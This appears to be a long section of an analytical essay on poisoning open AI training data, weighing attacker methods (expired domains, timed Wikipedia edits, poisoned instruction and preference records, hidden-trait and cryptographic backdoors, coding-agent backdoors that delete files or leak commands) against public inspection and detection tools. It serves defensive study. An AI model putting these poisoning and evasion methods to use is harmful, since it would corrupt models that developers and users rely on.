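The number of people an attacker reaches can depend heavily on which dataset they target. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten published lists of image addresses and recorded who requested the images. An attacker could have poisoned over 800 downloads during the six months of tracking. The rate ranged from at least 2 downloads a month for one of LAION's lists to at least 29 for CC-3M, an older and much smaller dataset. An attacker who chose CC-3M over that LAION list would therefore have reached perhaps fifteen times as many downloaders.

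However, Carlini and colleagues got those figures by owning some of the websites, and could not have got them from the lists alone. An attacker also can't learn much from a download count about who trains an important model on the data. The largest lists had few complete downloads, partly because people used them to make smaller collections. Someone who poisoned one of these lists could reach users who had never downloaded it.

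The value of imitating a dataset's style is harder to judge. Hu and colleagues compared poison written as imitation conversations with poison that stated the same rule in ordinary prose. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the prose reached 92.7% and the conversations only 3.2%. But the team deliberately withheld the conversation format the finished agent would use and drew on 32 other public formats instead. The result shows that generic imitation worked badly, but not how well an attacker would do after copying the real format from a published dataset.

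Graf and colleagues found a different pattern when they planted preferences between companies. They wrote the poison as a labelled conversation, a labelled question and answer, or unlabelled text. In the pretrained models, all three formats worked about equally well, shifting preferences by 17 to 21 percentage points. After clean instruction tuning of the largest model, the two labelled formats, which looked more like conversation, still shifted preferences by only just over 2 points, while the unlabelled text had no effect. Neither team compared an attacker who had read the target dataset with one who hadn't.

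The idea that thin coverage makes poisoning easier is still mostly a hypothesis. Graf and colleagues suggest that an attacker could more easily fill a large part of the available text in a language with little material online, but they didn't test this. Carlini and colleagues found that 22 of the 35 other Wikipedias they examined would have been easier to poison than the English one. They attribute this mainly to more predictable snapshots, and not at all to thin coverage of a subject. An attacker also doesn't need to read a training corpus to learn which languages have little text on the web.

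Coverage may also matter less for backdoors than for other poison. In the study by Souly and colleagues, models learned to respond to the trigger even when they were trained on far more clean text. Ordinary text doesn't contain an unusual trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the response. Clean records can directly contradict poison that has no trigger. If the invented Northgate records had no odd phrase in them, a thousand balanced answers about banks would probably weaken their effect. An attacker would do better to choose a subject with few balanced answers in the dataset, and reading the dataset would help them find one.

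Rehearsing an attack has a clearer practical value, and researchers rely on it too. For the language-switching experiments, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models whose publishers released the code, the intermediate versions and the internal state of the training program. The team could therefore resume training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and try different mixtures of poison without doing a full run each time. An attacker with enough computing power could do the same.

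But attackers don't have to rehearse on the target's own data. Hu and colleagues adapted the published recipe for Olmo 3 to models with a different design and a public web corpus, and found that plain prose worked better than imitation conversations. Someone planning to poison a closed developer's corpus could use that finding. So closing a developer's data doesn't stop attackers from rehearsing while similar data remains public, though it isn't clear how much worse a rehearsal on similar data would be than one on the developer's own.

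### Buying addresses and timing edits

Reading a dataset helps an attacker most when the dataset is a published list of web addresses. In the $60 attack that Carlini and colleagues described, the attacker buys lapsed domains and needs the list to know which ones will supply training images. The list also contains the captions. The attacker can replace an image on a purchased domain but can't change its caption, so they have to find captions that suit their purpose.

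Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, all from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000, and then trained a model that matches images with text. The model misclassified a chosen picture in the intended way 60% of the time. In a second test, the poison made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent more than 90% of the time. They didn't test an attacker who lacked the list, but someone buying lapsed domains without it would have had little idea whether any developer would ever visit them.

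An attacker who knows when Wikipedia's snapshots are made can time malicious edits to be included in them. Wikipedia makes snapshots of its English edition twice a month, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when the process would reach a particular article to within about half an hour. They estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits timed this way would end up in the snapshot, after accounting for edits that arrive too late and edits that editors undo before the article is copied.

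Their figures also allow a rough estimate of what the timetable is worth. They give the average time that editors take to detect vandalism as 2.5 hours. Two snapshots a month are about 365 hours apart, so an edit made at a random moment has a chance of

2.5 / 365 ≈ 0.7%

of being live when the snapshot process reaches the article. Knowing the timetable makes each edit nine or ten times as likely to get in. Wikipedia would probably ban anyone who attempted this on a large scale, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, but an attacker might not need many edits.

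In response to the study, the publishers of CC-3M, Conceptual 12M and four LAION datasets added hashes of their images. The researchers also updated the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains, giving users the option to check hashes. But three large datasets released after the first version of the study, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, had no hashes.

Publishing hashes helps only if people check them. Two older face datasets came with hashes, but for each dataset only one of the six most popular download scripts checked them. Checking also means losing a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images originally in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who insisted on a match would have discarded the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them probably harmless.

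Carlini and colleagues proposed copying Wikipedia's articles in random order over a full day, which they estimated would protect 89.5% of articles from a badly timed edit. The random order works a bit like the key in Kerckhoffs's cipher, since everyone can know the method and only that day's order has to stay secret. Wikipedia could instead hold each snapshot back and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Neither change would require Wikipedia to hide any of its text.

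### Contributing to instruction and preference data

An attacker who contributes directly to an instruction dataset has a much easier task than one who posts comments and hopes they are included. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, a 2023 study by Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and colleagues found that as few as 100 poisoned instruction examples could make T5, an older Google language model, treat an arbitrary phrase as negative. In the OpenAssistant collection, 100 messages would be about 0.06% of the total.

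Souly and colleagues later tested whether more clean examples would protect a newer model. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests, but mixed in poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger followed the request. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers train on their own data.

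A contributor therefore doesn't need to know how many other records an instruction dataset holds. They may want to read the dataset to make their records blend in, particularly if moderators review submissions, but none of these experiments included a moderator. Outsiders can also write to datasets that aren't public. Souly and colleagues point out that developers buy tuning data from contractors, and that an attacker could get a job with one. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less.

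Researchers have also attacked preference data. In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr poisoned the preferences used to train a reward model, a separate model that scores the main model's answers during training. *PoisonBench* (2024), by Tingchen Fu and colleagues, tested attacks on several kinds of preference training, including direct preference optimization, a common method that trains the model on preference pairs without a reward model. Both teams found that the attacks could work.

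According to Souly and colleagues, earlier work on tuning data, including all three of these studies, didn't examine how an attack's success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned records, and often reported only the share that was poisoned. If an attacker has to poison 1% of a small preference dataset, that figure alone doesn't show whether a dataset a hundred times larger would take the same number of poisoned records or a hundred times as many. The instruction experiments make it plausible that the number would stay the same, but models learn differently from preference pairs, so someone would have to test it.

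Later results suggest that clean preference data won't remove poison from an earlier stage. Hu and colleagues found that the file-path backdoor succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after instruction tuning, 91.3% after preference training on clean pairs and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A developer who carefully vets its preference data still has to worry about poisoned web text from earlier training.

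Outsiders can't always influence the preferences directly. A hostile OpenAssistant volunteer could have influenced the rankings, but Olmo 3 paired a strong model's answers with worse ones, so outsiders had no say in which answers were preferred.

### Poisoned coding agents

In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers examined the risk to programmers. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discussed how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead a coding agent to run malicious code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with that paper, measured how well one such attack works.

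They trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on a few thousand records of coding tasks. When a trigger appeared in something the agent read, the backdoor made it delete the user's files, leak the user's commands or give the attacker control of the machine. With 25 poisoned records for every 100 clean ones, the attack succeeded 33% to 63% of the time on software projects unlike those in training. With 50 for every 100, it succeeded 84% to 95% of the time. A short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks then repaired most of the damage to the model's other abilities but left the backdoor in place. The smaller model even scored higher than its clean version on one of two coding tests, 35.6% against 31.0%.

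Those proportions are far beyond what a volunteer could slip into a popular dataset. The attacker in this experiment is the dishonest developer from the earlier sections, who chooses all the tuning data, trains the model and publishes it for others to download. This developer has complete write access and does not need anyone else's published records.

If anything, this result favours openness. To work on unfamiliar projects, the backdoor needed poisoned records in which the model's written reasoning openly mentioned the trigger and the malicious action. When Syros and colleagues removed those remarks, the attack's success rate on such projects fell to 1% or less, although the larger model still carried it out 61% of the time on tasks like those in its training. Someone reading the training records might well have noticed the remarks, but an attacker like this one publishes the model and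 keeps the records private.

In *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, the business software company ServiceNow reports its own tests of three ways to compromise an agent's training. It describes direct manipulation of the tuning data as the most straightforward, and says an attacker could do this in practice by contributing poisoned examples to an open-source dataset that developers trust. That last claim is a judgement about what attackers could do. Success would depend on how the dataset handles contributions, and neither Syros and colleagues nor Souly and colleagues included a real project's reviewers in their experiments.

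### How much of the gain comes from writing

The amount of poison that gets into a corpus is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. An attacker needs some way to write to the corpus to make any attempts. Reading it can only raise the chance of success or help the attacker make better use of each success, so read access alone is useless for poisoning.

An attacker can poison a dataset effectively without reading it. Hu and colleagues imagined an attacker who knew nothing about the clean data, the model's design or the later training, and the attack still reached 92.7% with the largest model. More knowledge could have added at most about 7 percentage points. It might also have reduced the number of documents needed from half a million, which would matter more to a real attacker, but nobody has measured by how much. The researchers chose the kind of poison after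 seeing their own results, so a real attacker who knew as little as the imagined one might do worse.

An attacker gains most from reading how the data is collected. They can use an address list to choose which websites to buy, and a collection timetable to make a Wikipedia edit nine or ten times as likely to survive. Knowing the filters might also help them choose pages. A finished, fixed copy is much less useful because the attacker can no longer change it, though they can practise on it or learn from it for the next version. Souly and colleagues point out that defenders then have the advantage of acting second, since the attacker has to commit to the poison before defenders inspect the data with whatever methods they like.

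Most of the risk from a finished dataset exists before release and comes from who wrote the records. But if the publisher keeps accepting contributions, or publishes addresses without hashes, release can give an attacker both knowledge of the dataset and the opportunity to use that knowledge.

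## Estimate what public inspection will catch

Any poison in a released dataset stays there until a reader finds it. Nobody seems to have measured how many people read open training data or how carefully. Download counts don't help much, because people can train on a dataset without looking at it. The best evidence comes from a few flaws that outsiders found and reported.

### Flaws that outsiders have found

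In 2022, LAION released LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion image addresses with captions. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported in December 2023 that the dataset included many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel, the chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, had started looking that September after a tip. According to Fortune (2023), another researcher had seen suspicious keywords in the captions LAION had published with the addresses.

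The Stanford researchers searched for illegal images without looking at the pictures themselves. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that they mainly used tools such as PhotoDNA, Microsoft software that reduces a picture to a fingerprint and compares it with fingerprints of illegal images that child-protection organisations have already identified. They also searched for pictures similar to the confirmed matches and had outside organisations check them. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reported that they examined more than 32 million entries, about 0.6% of the list, and confirmed 1,008 images. The researchers thought the true number was much higher. LAION withdrew the dataset and later reissued it with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive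 AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*.

In 2026 the company Truffle Security searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, a total of 187 million files and 7.6 petabytes, for credentials such as passwords and access keys that people had left in by mistake. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reported 221,303 that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. These datasets came out at many different times, so the scan doesn't give a single delay between release and discovery. But Ayrey does trace one Amazon cloud key, which someone had pasted into a chatbot. The conversation ended up in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations released in 2023, and about 18 copies of it spread from there. The key still worked when Truffle tested it. Truffle told Hugging Face about its findings before publication, and it works with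 the companies that issue keys to get exposed ones cancelled.

Some of the credentials would also have been useful for poisoning. Ayrey counted 237 Hugging Face tokens with write access to the site, and 70 with administrator rights over an organisation's account. An attacker who found one of these first could have changed whatever models or datasets the account controlled, which reading a dataset does not usually allow.

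An error in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset released around the start of October 2023, looked more like poisoning. According to its Hugging Face page, the dataset has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, and GPT-4 scored the answers and wrote comments on them. Argilla, a company that made software for reviewing training data, was using the dataset to train a model. Its staff sorted the records from highest score to lowest and noticed bad answers at the top. According to dvilasuero's description of Argilla's model, GPT-4's comments on these answers were highly negative, but the score was usually 10, the maximum. A bug had turned the lowest scores into high ones.

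On 27 November 2023, dvsrepo opened a public task, *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (2023), to clean up the data. A colleague ran the comments through a program that classifies text as positive or negative, and found about 1,800 records that combined a top score with a negative comment. Argilla later narrowed the problem to roughly 2,000 records. It reported the bug to the dataset's publishers and warned the Hugging Face team behind Zephyr, a chatbot whose training data had the same fault.

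For about eight weeks, UltraFeedback marked some of the worst answers as the best. An attacker who moved the "preferred" mark would have the same effect. *Zephyr* had already finished training by the time anyone reported the error.

Cleanlab, which sells software for finding errors in data, had run a similar check that April. *Use Cleanlab to Improve LLMs* (Mauck and Mueller, 2023) reports that a quick run through the company's own software found various mistakes in human ratings Anthropic had published the year before.

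### What the finders already knew

In most of these cases, the finders started with a way to recognise a bad record. Thiel had fingerprints of known illegal images. Truffle knew what credentials look like and could test each one by trying to use it. Argilla comes closest to an exception, because its staff were browsing without a particular bug in mind. But they knew what a top-scoring answer should look like, and each faulty record contained a comment that contradicted its score.

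Anyone could read the LAION-5B list, but few people had Thiel's means of checking it for child sexual abuse material. In *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, a discussion mattmdjaga started on Hugging Face, a user asked about the filtering of another LAION dataset. A member of LAION replied that they didn't believe the organisation had access to all the fingerprints of known images.

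Three of the four finders also made software for checking data, and searching a famous public dataset advertises it well. This is encouraging for openness, because a company with a good poison scanner would have the same reason to run it on public data. But these companies look for what their products can detect. Truffle's search of 7.6 petabytes may be the largest of its kind, yet it provides no evidence about whether any of those datasets contain a backdoor.

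### Why accidental flaws are weak evidence about poison

Nobody was trying to hide the flaws in these datasets. People who leave a password in their code don't disguise it, and the UltraFeedback bug left wrong scores beside GPT-4 comments that didn't match them. But an attacker can choose records that look ordinary and test them against the same tools that readers use.

Accidental flaws can also be much more common than planted ones. The roughly 2,000 bad records in UltraFeedback affected about 3% of its prompts, so someone reading at random would have found one about every 32 prompts. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their largest model's training data. Backdoors also don't cause the everyday problems that lead people to ordinary bugs.

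Still, the cases give the many-eyes argument some support, because they show that outsiders sometimes inspect public data and find serious problems that the publishers missed. They also suggest that inspection can be slow even under good conditions. It took more than a year for anyone to report systematically on illegal images in LAION-5B, although the dataset was famous and child-protection organisations already had fingerprints of many of the images. Poison without a known fingerprint would probably take longer to find.

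### Has anyone found deliberate poison?

No one appears to have publicly confirmed that a hostile outsider poisoned a widely used open training dataset. Graf and colleagues simulated their web comments, and Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack through expired domains. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in models, calls attacks on web-scale data "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical". That assessment is also based on research demonstrations.

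At least one open corpus was deliberately poisoned by its own developers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues added 50 artificial conversations to the pretraining data for Apertus, each twice, to study whether planted behaviours survive later training. They chose harmless behaviours and published the conversations, so this wasn't a test of whether readers would notice.

The closest confirmed attack involved models, not datasets. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, the attacker appended a hidden program for controlling Windows computers to the model files. This shows that attackers use the site and that a complete scan can find a handful of hostile uploads among millions. But malware at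 the end of a file is a much more definite target for a scan than a misleading answer in a dataset.

Finding no poisoned data is more reassuring when readers were likely to catch it. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a particular dataset contains poison. If readers would have caught it nine times out of ten, their finding nothing should lower your estimate to about 2%. If they would have caught it only one time in twenty, your estimate should fall only to about 19%. For most open datasets, nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the truth, so a clean record shouldn't change anyone's mind much.

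### Searching a whole corpus

People can now search a pretraining corpus in seconds, though it is too long for anyone to read in full. For *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of web text and put the index online for anyone to use. The index sorts every position in the text by the characters that follow it. This places all copies of a phrase next to each other, so the program can find them without reading the rest. The compressed index is 44% of the size of the original text.

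Building the index took 50 days on one computer with 128 virtual processors, and would have taken 19 hours on 75 of them. The team estimates that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte of text, would take one such computer 1,200 days. Once the index was built, counting the copies of a short phrase took less than half a second, and retrieving a short passage around one copy took up to two seconds.

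Xu and colleagues also knew exactly what they were looking for when they used the index to search for questions from well-known AI tests. A model trained on those questions may get a misleadingly high score. In one large corpus, they found nearly complete copies of 27.7% of the questions they sampled from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 40.1% of the passages they sampled from SQuAD, a reading test.

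The index finds only exact matches with the same capitalization. A search for "under a copper moon", the trigger in the invented Northgate Bank records, would miss a record that began "Under a copper moon". *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search tool that also finds similar wording. Its index of a 1.4-trillion-token corpus took 53.8 hours to build and filled 21.6 terabytes, including the text. At the same rate, indexing the 5.9 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3 would take between nine and ten days.

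Neither tool helps much until someone suspects a particular phrase, and a reader who has never heard of Northgate has no reason to search for copper moons. But once a reader has found one suspicious record, search can quickly turn up others like it. Work on images suggests how much a few confirmed examples can help. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) gave a program a few pictures that an inspector had identified as clean or poisoned, and had it look for other poisoned ones. On a standard set of small pictures, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned ones in every test of attacks without a trigger, and discarded less than 2% of the data.

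### Asking a language model to review the data

A language model can read far more records than a person and doesn't need an exact phrase to search for. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested how well a language model could catch customers who use a company's training service to make its model harmful. They gave datasets from eight attacks and five harmless projects to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They chose attacks that get past ordinary content filters, which check one record at a time.

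When the auditing model could only open individual records, it caught 23.1% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. When it could also summarise the whole dataset, question the target model before and after training, and run tests and code, it caught 56.2% at the same rate. These figures are rough because the researchers ran only 100 audits of harmless datasets, so a 1% rate means one false alarm. With no false alarms allowed, the auditing model caught 6.2% of the attacks using the full set of tools.

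For public datasets, even a 1% false-alarm rate causes a lot of work. Suppose ten of 100,000 public datasets contain poison about as hard to spot as these attacks. A reviewer that reads only the data would flag two or three of the ten, along with about 1,000 harmless datasets that someone would have to investigate. Reviewers would need a trained model as well as the data to get the higher detection rate.

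Egler and colleagues also found it hard to catch attacks that hid a small amount of bad data in a large harmless dataset. In their version of the attack, 1% of the records were bad, so a model that opened only a few records could easily miss all the bad ones. Having a model summarise every record avoids this but takes more compute. Newer models are much stronger than Sonnet 4 and would probably do better, though attackers can use newer models too.

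Few figures have been published on the cost of inspecting training data. *ToxScreen* (2026), a method for testing whether a model has been poisoned, describes about 24,000 calls to a Claude model as "prohibitively expensive" and uses a small open model instead. Those calls would have judged a model's answers rather than training data, but reviewing each of the 2.25 million instruction examples for the larger thinking version of Olmo 3 would take about 94 times as many. A large developer could afford that more easily than a volunteer or a university group.

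### How many records someone has to read

Without a phrase to search for or a reliable scanner, a reader can still take a random sample. Suppose a dataset has N records, k of them are poisoned, and a reader who sees a poisoned record recognises it with probability q. Each random draw then has a chance of qk/N of producing a catch. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − qk/N)^n, so the chance of catching at least one poisoned record is

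1 − (1 − qk/N)^n.

For a 95% chance, n must be about 3N/(qk). The table gives the number of records for k = 250, which was enough poisoned documents for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. The smallest dataset is the size of Alpaca, an early instruction dataset from Stanford.

| Records in the dataset | q = 1 | q = 0.14 | q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52,000 | 622 | 4,450 | 12,500 |
| 2.25 million | 27,000 | 193,000 | 539,000 |
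| 1 billion | 12 million | 86 million | 240 million |

The middle value of q comes from a test on images cited by Han and colleagues. In it, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned pictures when the attacker had altered them slightly but left their labels correct. Nobody has a comparable figure for instruction data. To estimate one, a publisher could plant harmless fake poison, as the Apertus team did, but keep the list of planted examples private until readers had reported what they found.

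At a minute per record, reading 622 records takes about ten hours, and reading 12,500 takes about five weeks full-time. One determined person could check a small instruction dataset fairly well, even if they were likely to miss any given poisoned record. At the same rate, even a reader who never missed one would need more than 110 working years to read 12 million documents from a pretraining corpus.

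Attacks that need more poisoned documents are easier to catch. Hu and colleagues used about half a million in their main experiments. If an attacker placed that many in a corpus of a billion documents, a reader who could recognise them would probably find one by sampling only about 6,000.

Readers can also improve their odds by sampling only the records most likely to be poisoned. Suppose 2,000 of the 52,000 records are about banking and all 250 poisoned ones are among them. A perfect reader who samples only the banking records needs 23 of them for a 95% chance, compared with 622 from the whole dataset. LAION-5B is an extreme case, with roughly 3,000 suspected images among five billion. Someone viewing random entries would have had to look at about five million for a 95% chance of seeing one, but Thiel had fingerprints and a tip to narrow the search.

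People sometimes read random samples for other reasons. *Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 random pairs from UltraFeedback to study how its labels trade helpfulness against safety. If 250 of the dataset's 64,000 pairs had been poisoned, a sample of this size would have had an 86% chance of including at least one. But if readers recognized only 5% of the poisoned pairs they saw, the chance of catching one would have been about 9%, and people studying something else may well recognize fewer.

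### Why more readers may not help

The formula treats misses as independent, but readers may miss the same kind of poison every time. Suppose that one reader in twenty always spots a particular trick and the other nineteen never do. The average recognition rate is still 5%, but a single reader who checks 12,500 records now has only about a 5% chance of finding anything. Raising that chance back to 95% would take about 60 different readers, each checking a separate sample of 1,000 records. As with Raymond's software testers, the benefit comes from readers who differ from one another. Extra readers don't help if nobody can recognise the poison, as with some of the data in *Phantom Transfer* (2026).

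Extra readers also add little if they all look at the same records. The preview on the UltraFeedback page shows ten prompts, all from Evol-Instruct, which supplied about 10,000 of the dataset's 64,000 prompts. Readers who stop at that preview won't see a poisoned record from any other source.

Even if a preview were a fair sample, ten records from a dataset of 52,000 with 250 poisoned ones would have only a 4.7% chance of including a poisoned record. A thousand people reading the same ten can't raise that chance. If each of them read a different random ten, they would cover close to 10,000 records and would almost certainly find poison if they could recognise it. Even if they recognised only 5% of the poisoned records they read, they would have about a 91% chance of catching at least one. A publisher that wants help from casual visitors could therefore show each one a different random sample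 and track which records people have checked.

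## Allow for poison that readers cannot see

Some training data changes a model's behaviour even though every record looks harmless. Readers can't catch this kind of poison by sampling more records.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) took a language model with an odd trait, such as a strong preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model, which lacked the trait, on those numbers, and it came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies could pass from the first model to the second in the same way. Nature published the peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in 2026.

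Someone reading the numbers would have found nothing to report, because no record was about owls. The researchers don't know how the trait transfers. According to a press release from Nature Asia, the journal's regional site, they tested simple traits, such as favourite animals and trees, so it is unclear how more complex traits would behave.

The effect is also limited to cases where the teacher and the student share the same base model, according to Cloud and colleagues. An attacker would therefore have to guess which base model a developer will start from. That is easy if the attacker is willing to target anyone who adapts a popular public model, and harder if the target pretrains its own.

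### A dataset that passed every check

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues got round this limit. They took the prompts from Alpaca's 52,000 records and had a teacher model write new, short answers. They gave the teacher, either Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a hidden instruction to love a chosen target and let that affect its answers. The four main targets were Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom.

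The team then deleted every record that matched any of about a hundred patterns related to the target. For the United Kingdom, these included "lovely", "fish and chips" and the names of British scientists. Another language model scored each remaining record three times for any trace of the sentiment, and the team deleted records that scored above zero even once.

The remaining data looked like training in how to give short answers. One prompt in the pro-UK dataset asked what an API is, and the answer was "A software intermediary." Student models trained on this data still picked up the sentiment. The team asked each student fifty versions of a question about its favourite country, religion or leader, and counted how often it named the target. Students trained on answers written without the hidden instruction almost never named it. The effect also carried over between model families, so training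 on Gemma's answers could change GPT-4.1.

Draganov and colleagues tested eleven data-level defences, one of them a control that deleted a random tenth of the records. The others were two filters based on word frequency, two language-model judges, a paraphrase of every answer, four statistical methods that look for unusual clusters of records, and a classifier trained on examples of the poison. The stronger judge was told the target, the teacher model and exactly how the attack worked. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on Gemma's answers.

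| Target | Random tenth deleted | Judge told how the attack works | Every answer paraphrased | Classifier trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Joseph Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

The informed judge flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned records. Simpler versions of the filters flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean ones, so a flag was almost no evidence that a record was poisoned. One pro-UK answer the judge removed was a message to a friend whose pet had died, which began "Oh, love, how dreadful". The filters did catch every poisoned record in an older backdoor dataset that used a strange word as its trigger.

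Paraphrasing cut the pro-Reagan answers by more than two thirds, which is more than the "marginal reductions" the paper describes. It didn't help with the United Kingdom. The apparent rise there could be chance, because each figure rests on about fifty questions. The classifier stopped the pro-Stalin effect completely but left much of the other three effects. The team had trained it on poison for the same four targets, which gave it an advantage no real defender would have.

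Draganov and colleagues also made data by adjusting the teacher's internal activity directly, and left in the answers that openly praised the target. Students trained on this data usually picked up less of the sentiment than students trained on the filtered, harmless-looking answers, which the researchers call confusing. If the result holds up, how biased a record looks is a poor guide to its effect on a model, which should worry anyone who relies on reading the data to find poison.

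### Who could carry out such an attack

The datasets in these experiments were entirely poisoned unless otherwise stated, and diluting them with clean records weakened the attack. A set with 2,000 poisoned records and 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, so the share of poison mattered rather than the number of poisoned records. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for their 250 documents. At the same 40% share, an attacker would have to poison 900,000 of the 2.25 million instruction examples used to train the larger thinking version of Olmo 3.

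Someone who publishes a whole dataset can do that, and so can whoever controls the model that writes a dataset's answers, but a volunteer who slips in a few dozen records can't. The second position is common because developers often have one model write training data for another, as Ai2 did with DeepSeek R1. An attacker could also be a contractor selling a closed dataset.

The team also made a version of the poison with a trigger. They rewrote the prompts with a model told to love Reagan, wrote the answers with a model told to love Catholicism, and filtered out references to both. Half of the 50,000 records in the dataset were poisoned. Student models trained on it named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan, and neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing prevented this. Using Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the target worked much worse.

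The results varied widely by model and topic. After training on 20,000 of Gemma's answers, Alibaba's Qwen3 named Reagan 96% of the time but Catholicism only 12%. The newer Gemma 4 named Reagan 6% of the time. GPT-4.1 failed to produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset, perhaps because it refused to adopt the persona. An attacker would have to test each combination of models and topic, and might not know which model the victim would train.

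The study measured attitudes in short answers from models that had ordinary training on example answers. Draganov and colleagues didn't test whether the method could make a model write insecure code, or whether it works with reinforcement learning. They also ran no formal test with human readers. The records looked harmless to them and to the judges, so other readers would probably miss the poison too, but the study didn't measure how often.

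The poison also leaves some trace across a whole dataset. The classifier sorted single records into five groups, one clean and one for each target, and was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That accuracy is nearly useless for judging one record. But if the classifier were only guessing on 10,000 records, its score would almost always fall within a percentage point of 20%, so a ten-point gap would be obvious. A defender might therefore learn that a dataset is poisoned without being able to identify the poisoned records, but they would first need examples of poison for the right target, which is a demanding requirement.

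### A secret that never appears in the corpus

Hidden poison can work in pretraining too, at least in small models. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) wanted to help dataset owners find out who had trained on their data. They chose a secret prompt and reply, both made of random tokens, and kept them out of the corpus. Instead, they searched for other passages that would change a model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret would, and scattered these through the data, where they made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. New models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch, learned the secrets well enough for a statistical test to detect them with near certainty.

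Passing the test takes much less than a working backdoor, though. The test checks whether each token of the secret reply is among the model's most likely candidates, for example the top 20 out of about 49,000, so the model might never write the reply. The person planting the secret also has to know the model's design and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, but open developers publish both. A reader might well notice the passages, because the search selected them for their effect on the weights and not for making sense, but reading them wouldn't reveal the secret.

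### What the undetectability theorems assume

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable, but their proofs concern attackers who control training or the finished model, not attackers who place records in someone else's dataset.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a dishonest company to train a loan approval model. The model does well in tests, but the company keeps a key that shows it how to alter any application slightly so that the model approves it. In one of the paper's constructions, the company adds a digital signature check, the kind used to prove who wrote a message, to a finished model. Someone who can only query the model will never find an input on which its output differs from the clean version's, but this guarantee doesn't cover someone who can inspect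 the model's internals.

In another construction, which is harder to detect, the company trains correctly on the agreed data but cheats when it picks the random numbers that training starts from. Even an inspector with all the weights and training data can't tell that anything is wrong, unless they can solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Publishing the data wouldn't help the bank, because the data is clean.

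The proof of this stronger result covers simple classifiers, not language models. Goldwasser and colleagues also think that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable. They discuss having the customer supply the random numbers as one remedy, which resembles Zingg and colleagues' proposal to choose training records with public randomness.

In 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues applied cryptography to transformers, the design behind today's language models. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), they wrote the cryptographic check directly into the weights, so even someone who has the weights can't work out how to trigger the backdoor. This attack also requires control of the weights, and people reading training records could not notice it.

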